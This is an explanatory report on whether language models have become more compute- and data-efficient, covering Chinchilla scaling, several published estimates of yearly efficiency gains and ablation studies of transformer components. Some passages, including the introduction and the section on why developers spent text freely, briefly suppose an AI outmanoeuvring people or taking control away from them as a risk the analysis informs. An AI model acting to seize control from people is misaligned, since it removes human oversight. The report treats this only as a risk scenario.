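# Whether AI models have become more data-efficient, and what that implies for risk

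## What compute efficiency and data efficiency mean

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes enormous amounts of computation and text. A training method is compute-efficient if it reaches a given level of ability with little computation, and data-efficient if it reaches that level with little data, which can be text, other kinds of examples, or attempts at a task. One kind of efficiency can rise while the other falls, but people often group them together as "efficiency" or "algorithmic progress".

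The computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability has dropped quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that it falls several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. It is much less clear whether models also now learn more from each piece of data. Developers may instead have improved models mostly by supplying more text, better text and more computing power. The answer affects some arguments about danger from AI, such as how soon small groups could build dangerous systems and whether an AI could learn fast enough in unfamiliar situations to take control away from people.

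### What happens in training

A language model processes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, often many billions of them, are numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the very long first stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. It repeats this across the whole dataset, and one full pass is called an epoch. Post-training then trains the model further on demonstrations, people's preferences and specific tasks.

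Researchers usually measure a model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To compute loss, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2 means about 1 in 7. Loss is a proxy for the capabilities people care about, such as writing working code. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes loss from these capabilities because loss improves smoothly, while a practical capability may appear abruptly.

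The amount of computation, or compute, is a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the compute. Then, roughly:

C = 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

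### The Chinchilla scaling law

How does loss depend on size and text? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team then built to test it. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because the next word isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

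The original constants had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the law, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Because the data exponent, β, is so small, halving the data penalty takes nearly seven times as much text.

Because C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens when the compute budget is fixed. The original study's main methods and the refit both give a best split of about 20 tokens per parameter.

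The formula also shows two ways to reach the same loss with less text. The first is to make the model bigger, which shrinks the size penalty and leaves room for a larger data penalty. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. This approach reduces the text needed, usually by using more compute, but doesn't change the method of learning. The second is to change the constants, with a lower B or a higher β, so that a model of the same size reaches a lower loss with the same text. When people ask whether AI has become better at learning from data, they usually mean the second.

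### Reading efficiency off a graph

The table shows what two invented methods, Old and New, each need to reach three levels of loss. Old trains large models on little text, while New trains smaller models on more text.

| Loss reached | Old: tokens (billions) | Old: compute (10^18 FLOP) | New: tokens (billions) | New: compute (10^18 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3.2 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 9.6 |
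| 3.0 | 4 | 96 | 8 | 38.4 |

A method's learning curve shows how its loss falls as compute increases. On a graph with loss on the vertical axis and compute on the horizontal axis, a horizontal line at a loss of 3.0 crosses New's curve at a compute of 38.4 and Old's at 96. Old needs 2.5 times as much compute for the same result, so New is 2.5 times as compute-efficient.

That ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the improvement and C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well.

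If the bottom axis shows tokens instead of compute, the same horizontal line crosses Old's curve at 4 billion and New's at 8 billion. New is therefore half as data-efficient as Old, although it was 2.5 times as compute-efficient on the same training runs.

The main reason to compare the data needed for a fixed level of performance, rather than scores at a fixed budget, is that the result is easier to interpret. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, notes that needing half the data has a clear meaning, whereas nobody knows whether twice the score on a game means playing twice as well. Comparing scores at a fixed budget is still useful. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, point out that the same improvement lets people with little data reach a level that was out of their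 range and lets people with a lot of data go further than anyone could before.

Davidson and colleagues note that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a mathematics test doesn't make a model as good overall as one with five times the compute. The gain may also vary with scale, in which case a single multiplier holds only at one compute budget. The invented methods in the table keep the same ratio in every row, but the curves for real methods can diverge as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute.

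Sources also use different terms. OpenAI uses "algorithmic efficiency" to mean what this report calls compute efficiency, while Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean performance per dollar, which also improves when chips get cheaper. Measuring compute in FLOP excludes the effect of chip prices. Epoch AI uses "software progress" to mean any reduction in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data.

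Better data also makes data efficiency harder to interpret. Two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in quality and repetition, which is why *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) calls token count an imperfect proxy for information. If a developer removes junk pages and the model then needs half as many tokens, the data curve shifts left even though the learning method is the same. Tucker and colleagues count this as data efficiency. That is reasonable for measuring how much data somebody has to collect, but it can't show that models have become better at learning.

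### Which data to count

There is a further ambiguity, about when the counting starts.

To measure data efficiency in learning from scratch, one starts with an untrained model and counts all the data it learns from. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fix a collection of 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute, and study how low the loss can go. To compare two methods, they estimate how much more text the weaker one would need to reach the same loss.

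Data efficiency can also be measured by counting only the extra data that a model needs to learn one more task after its general training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, gave small models up to 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text and only 4 million tokens from a target subject, such as mathematics or computer code. Their measure of data efficiency counts only the 4 million. In the extreme case, the new data is a few worked examples in the user's prompt, and the model's parameters don't change.

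The same model can require a lot of training data but only a few examples to pick up a new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a model that had seen far more text than a person does in a lifetime and could often pick up a task from a few examples or even one. According to the paper, it is unclear how much the model learns from these examples and how much it recognises tasks it met during training. Either way, this ability relies on an enormous amount of earlier training text, and a comparison that leaves out that text will overstate the model's data efficiency.

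Agents are programs that act, observe the results and adjust. Their data are their own trials, so their data efficiency is usually called sample efficiency. Dorner defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. A sample here is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. Whether low sample efficiency matters depends on where the trials happen. A simulator can run them quickly, cheaply and without risk. A robot in a real workshop is slow and breaks, so a method that needs a billion attempts may be fine for a game but useless for assembling goods. An agent can also start from a model already trained on a large amount of text. Its few trials then raise the same question about earlier data as GPT-3's few examples.

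### Gopher and Chinchilla

Two DeepMind models show the difference between compute efficiency and data efficiency. Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. This was consistent with the advice of the time, from Kaplan and colleagues, that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher.

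Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. It had a quarter of the parameters, so it also took less compute to run. Chinchilla also had an improved optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large, and the team had predicted the result from the law.

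So compute efficiency rose. Data efficiency is a little harder to read, because Chinchilla used nearly five times as much text and also performed better, and a fair comparison needs equal performance. The scaling law can supply one. With the refitted constants, it gives the following:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
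| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text, while Chinchilla's came almost equally from too little text and too small a model. By the same formula, a model of Gopher's size would have matched Chinchilla's loss after about 540 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about 2.6 times that much text, but the larger model would have needed roughly one and a half times Chinchilla's compute.

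These figures are rough, because the law was fitted to much smaller models than either of these and the uncertainty on B is more than half its value. It is still clear that one of the best-known efficiency gains in the field increased the amount of data models need, because in this formula a larger model always needs less text to reach the same loss.

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on MMLU when both were given the same five worked examples in the prompt, so we can't conclude that it was a worse learner in every sense. It may have made better use of the examples, or it may simply have known more law and biology already. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

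### Why developers spent text freely

DeepMind's choices were reasonable in its situation. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in what they call the infinite data regime, meaning that they had more text than any of their training runs would use in one epoch. Text from the web cost little compared with the compute needed to process it. A developer in that position wants the lowest loss for its compute, so it would be worse off using a method that saves text but needs more compute.

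The cost of running a model also pushes developers to use more text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of queries would rather train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues describe developers going as far as 2,000 tokens per parameter. That looks wasteful if we consider only the amount of text used, and it tells us almost nothing about how little text a developer could manage with if text were scarce.

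Training text is becoming scarcer relative to compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows about 3%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) argues that the assumption of unlimited fresh text no longer describes the field well. Developers now have a reason to economise on data that they didn't have in 2022, so a poor record on data efficiency up to then is weak evidence that large savings are impossible.

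Different arguments about risk depend on different kinds of improvement: in compute efficiency, learning from scratch, learning one more task, or learning from trials. Some also depend on whether the gain came from better learning methods, better data, or more compute. A small group that wants to copy a dangerous model cares about the total cost, so it would benefit from a fall in the compute required, whatever the cause. An AI trying to outmanoeuvre people in a situation nobody has written about would have to learn from a handful of its own attempts, and reducing the compute needed for pre-training doesn't by itself give it that ability.

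## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

To measure the fall in required compute, researchers need systems from different years that perform equally well, and a record of the compute used to train each. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI ran an early test of this kind on image recognition, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 each year. The fall was faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer, the design that most language models still use, matched a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, a nearly fourfold reduction each year.

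Retraining old and new models side by side gives a clean comparison, but it is very expensive for large language models. Researchers therefore usually infer the trend from the date, compute and performance of language models that other people have already trained. Nearly all the central estimates from this work are that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold a year, but the estimated rates still differ a lot.

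### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It measures performance by loss on three collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two from Wikipedia, because researchers had reported results on these for many years. Fitting a version of the Chinchilla scaling law with an added time trend, it estimates that the pre-training compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between about 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

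An earlier preprint gave a much narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Between the two versions, the team corrected some errors in the data and changed how they combined their results. They had tried many equations for how loss depends on size, text and time. At first they pooled the ten best-performing fits, which could include the same equation several times with slightly different settings. In the final version they pooled across different equations. Their preferred equation alone gives 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3, so much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which equation is right.

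If the 8-month halving trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of about 22,000. Nobody has observed a gain that large directly, and Ho and colleagues warn against trusting the extrapolation. Over the same years, developers increased the compute they used about a millionfold. Although people cite their paper for fast algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to better methods.

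### Splitting the gain between parameters and data

Since compute is roughly 6ND, a model can need less of it by having fewer parameters, by training on less text, or both. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the two savings separately, which makes their paper a rare direct estimate of the trend in data efficiency. They let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

N_eff = N × e^(pt)

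D_eff = D × e^(qt)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since some reference date, p is the rate at which parameter efficiency improves, and q is the rate for data efficiency. If q were 0.69, a model of the same size would need half as much text each year to reach the same loss. Compute is proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency improves at the rate p + q. The main version of the fit leaves out E, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and text, because the data weren't sufficient to estimate it precisely.

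The coefficients in the preferred fit imply that p is about zero and q is about 1.27, so the text needed to reach a given loss fell about 3.5-fold a year, while the number of parameters needed stayed about the same. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that almost all of the gain in pre-training efficiency was a gain in data efficiency.

But the split is fragile. The paper also reports coefficients for several variations on the fit, and the same calculation gives very different answers for them:

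| Version of the fit | Text needed for a given loss, per year | Parameters needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | falls 3.5-fold | about flat |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's own training text | falls 3.2-fold | falls 1.2-fold |
| Repeated passes over the text count in full | falls about 50-fold | rises 1.7-fold |
| Repeated passes count for less each time | falls about 15-fold | rises 1.2-fold |
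| Allowing for similarity between models from the same paper | falls about 20-fold | rises 1.5-fold |

A fiftyfold yearly fall in the text needed isn't believable. It appears because the equation matches the data about equally well when the estimate of q goes up and the estimate of p goes down. Ho and colleagues report that neither rate is statistically significant by itself, although the total is. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, returned to the question for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called the result "pretty weak evidence". Small changes to the optimisation settings sometimes shift most of the estimated gain from data to parameters.

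Even a stable split wouldn't show whether models had become better learners, because the equation can't distinguish better use of data from better data. In one comparison in the paper, researchers rebuilt a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and put Wikipedia and other high-quality text into a training set of fixed size. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the Wikipedia benchmark fell from 8.27 to 5.59. The paper equates a year of algorithmic progress with a reduction of about 10% in perplexity, so the change in data had the same effect as more than three years of progress. The team expects the problem to affect only a small number of models in their dataset, mainly from around the time of GPT-2.

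In a similar study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the required compute halved every 9 months. By contrast, most of that progress let models make better use of compute rather than data. So there is some direct evidence that language models came to need less text in pre-training, but it depends on one unstable coefficient, and higher-quality text could explain it.

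### Newer models on a common scale

Loss on old Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of models that write software. Newer benchmarks each cover only a short period, because the best models score close to 100% within a year or two, while older models would have scored close to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

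The next step is to convert capability into compute. The paper assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation contains four models of different sizes with a common recipe. The average was 0.168. They then worked out b for the most capable models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The central estimate is therefore a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

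This number depends heavily on k. The yearly fall is 4-fold with k from Llama 2 and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. The 95% intervals across the three generations run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The team doesn't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. When they estimated k from every model whose compute they knew, the yearly fall dropped to 2.7-fold. A simple regression on compute and release date raised it to 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40.

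Part of the difficulty is that developers improved their recipes and increased their compute at the same time. This makes it hard to separate the two effects with a regression, and a slightly different set-up can greatly change how much of the improvement is attributed to each. The 2024 paper had the same problem.

### Lines through the cheapest models

Researchers can also measure the fall more directly, without an equation for how capability depends on compute. They pick a capability level and find the first model to reach it. Then they mark every later model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model that did, and draw a line through the marked points. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute.

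Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, along with the models' scores on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and estimated how fast the compute needed for each capability level fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other research, Scher gave a best guess of 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

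Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The method is easy to understand but very sensitive to individual models, because each line often has only a handful of points. At one capability level, Scher estimated a 30,000-fold fall per year. That line began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and about a week later Anthropic released a model at the same level that had used much less. The difference arose because Anthropic was using compute more efficiently than xAI, not because anyone discovered a huge saving that week. The *Rosetta Stone* paper points out an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4,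 performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating that over a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or over 200 million-fold.

Errors in the compute estimates are also a problem. The method picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level, so a model is more likely to end up on the line if its compute is underestimated.

When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted lines to their own data, their estimates of the yearly fall in required compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. The estimate was 300-fold for capabilities between 1.3 and 1.6 on their scale, but 10-fold for those between 1.4 and 1.7. Individual estimates are not very informative, because moving the window by a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 can change them that much. The median across many capability levels is more robust. When Scher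 left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

The 2024 paper drew two lines through models that matched particular language models from 2019 to 2023, and found that the compute needed halved in about 12 months on one line and 17 months on the other. These declines, twofold per year or less, are slower than its main estimate.

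### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. Researchers can observe this fairly directly because both the first developer and the later ones have trained models with that capability.

Frontier progress is how much the most capable models of the day improve because of better methods. It is harder to express in compute, because that requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new level. Measuring it for GPT-4, for example, would require training a model with ten or a hundred times GPT-4's compute but only the techniques of GPT-4's time. Nobody does this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

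There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than frontier progress. Followers know that the capability is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). But extra compute may bring diminishing improvements at the frontier. A modest improvement in method could then replace a very large amount of compute, and frontier progress would look very fast when measured in FLOP.

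The main *Rosetta Stone* estimate is closer to measuring frontier progress, since it follows the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Including the distilled models changed the estimate from 6-fold to about 5-fold, so distillation made little visible difference. But developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so some models counted as undistilled may also have learned from other models.

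Catch-up progress is more relevant to the risk of small groups copying today's strongest models, while frontier progress is more relevant to how quickly AI could improve if developers had plenty of ideas but no additional chips.

### Unequal developers and missing data

The researcher Parker Whitfill has criticised another assumption in the fitted models. In Ho's 2024 equation, efficiency depends only on the date, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In reality, some have much better algorithms and data than others, and those with the most money for compute can usually also afford the best researchers.

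If the richest developers also have the best methods, their models outperform others because of both compute and methods, but the equation includes only compute. It therefore overstates what compute contributes and understates the yearly progress in methods. If instead the developers with little compute have learned to use it unusually well, it overstates that progress. According to Epoch AI's February article, Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates. Ho accepts that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Still, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill wrote with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, gives a threefold fall per year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

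All of these estimates also provide little information about post-training, although much of the recent improvement in reasoning models came from it. Few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. Anthropic has given a figure of threefold a year for post-training, but describes it as informal and doesn't explain it. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that, on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times more compute. That was a single jump, and nobody knows how often to expect another.

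Leaving out post-training compute can also make progress look faster than it is. If a dataset records only pre-training compute, a model that used a lot of compute in post-training will seem to have needed less than it did. Scher's data mostly omits post-training compute. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the data, which would make the error small, but names Grok 4 as an exception. The error will grow if developers shift more of their compute to post-training.

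Developers may also have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies advertise with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the advertised benchmarks, a gap that is small next to the frontier's progress of 0.55 units a year and could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, though neither group of benchmarks directly measures how useful a model is at work.

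Based on this evidence, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes post-training. The table compares it with the other estimates.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fitted equation, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
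| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Fitted equation | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *Rosetta Stone* (2025) | Fitted equation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Rosetta Stone* (2025) | Simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| *Rosetta Stone* (2025) | Lines through the cheapest models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI (2025) | Lines, plus judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

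The rows are less independent than they look, since several use Epoch AI's compute data and Ho worked on most of them. Separate support comes from Ho's simple comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on the MMLU exam questions. The relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models implies an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year.

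I trust "several-fold" more than any particular number, and the higher figures imply odd things over long periods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which Ho finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Either the long-run rate is lower, or much of the gain came from better data, methods whose advantage grows with scale, or something else besides a steady stream of new algorithms.

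### The price of using a model

The price of using a model can move differently from the compute needed to train it, though people often quote falling prices as evidence of the same trend. For example, the newer of the two Alibaba models took about a tenth of the older one's training compute but cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens to reach an answer. Conversely, a developer can use extra training compute on a small model to save on running costs.

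Prices have fallen fast. OpenAI has called 40-fold a year a reasonable estimate of how quickly the cost of a given level of intelligence has dropped over the last few years. Other estimates vary widely with the task and with what they measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, cites earlier work by Epoch AI in which the price per token fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another.

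A price per token leaves out how many tokens the model uses, which matters a great deal for reasoning models because they write out long chains of working. *The Price of Progress* instead measures the cost of achieving a given benchmark result, which fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and some from companies cutting their prices to compete. To remove these effects, Gundlach and co-authors looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms. That rate matches the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but it measures savings in running models, so it doesn't confirm that training has become cheaper at the same rate.

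## How much of the gain comes from new algorithms and how much from scale

The compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen several-fold each year. This could be because researchers keep finding better methods, or a few old inventions could account for most of the measured progress. The second is possible because some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses, and developers increased their compute enormously over the same years.

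Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They trained old and new kinds of language model at small scale to measure how much compute each improvement saved, and found that most saved very little.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In a test called an ablation, the team replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version and retrained the model. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a chance of about 1 in 200, so these were very weak models.

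| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of calculations | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Encoding with fixed sine waves | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | under 1.05-fold |

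The savings from these four changes also don't multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a combined saving of about 3.5-fold, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

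They found the same pattern when they included the transformer itself. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the required compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7.

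The team then included rough estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters on each token), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the combined gain to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

### Why an advantage can grow with compute

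All of these measurements come from models trained with around 10^15 FLOP. By 2023, Epoch AI's trend line for notable AI models had reached roughly ten million times as much compute, and an improvement may help much more at that scale.

To see why, suppose that the loss above its floor E falls as a power of compute, with exponent p for the old method and q for the new one:

old method: L − E = a/C^p

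new method: L − E = b/C^q

If someone trains the new method with compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C′ to reach the same loss. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

C′ = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is greater than p, the gain keeps growing as compute grows, even if nobody changes the new method.

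Gundlach and colleagues estimated the exponents by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They got 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The small difference between them has a large effect because both curves are so flat. Cutting avoidable loss by 10% takes 4.8 times as much compute for an LSTM and 3.1 times as much for a transformer. With these exponents, q/p − 1 is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

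A transformer built to the 2017 recipe had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Later design changes therefore seem to give a roughly constant saving. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

The other change that became more valuable with scale was the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's advice favoured larger models over more text, and the resulting imbalance got worse as training compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law, rather than an experiment, to calculate the gain from switching. It was only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend-line figure they use for 2023.

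Putting these together, they reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements with a constant gain | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress, and both depend on scale. This share is calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. The team estimates that total progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give computer hardware in ten years.

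The reconstruction comes to about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for the trend it is meant to explain. Data selection, untested inventions or errors in the exponents could account for the difference.

These figures are for compute, but they allow a rough estimate of the saving in data. The scaling runs used 40 tokens per parameter for both designs, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of tokens. If a transformer matches an LSTM with a hundredth of the compute, it should need about a tenth of the text. The 7.9-fold compute saving at small scale would correspond to a nearly 3-fold saving in text. The team didn't measure data efficiency, but this estimate suggests that the transformer was better at learning from text. The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, made models use more text.

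### Progress measured after the last invention

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a hypothetical to show how scaling alone can look like algorithmic progress. Everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, and from then until 2025 developers train bigger transformers without improving the algorithms. Suppose a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Someone who measures progress against the LSTM will find another tenfold gain over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though the algorithms didn't change.

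Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it doesn't grow at all, because the team assumes a constant 2-fold advantage. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much worse off a developer would be with the technology of 2012, while the second shows whether anyone has recently found something better.

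This makes it risky to project a measured trend forward. A rate measured against an old method can stay high for years after researchers run out of ideas, as long as compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the part of the progress that depends on it would stop.

It is less clear how much this affected Ho and colleagues' estimate. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that their dataset contains many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a good statistical fit should show no progress over those years. The objection is right in principle, but Ho and colleagues' equation gives every model the same exponents, and compute rose along with the date, so a steeper curve can easily show up in the fit as steady improvement over time.

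### How far to trust the extrapolation

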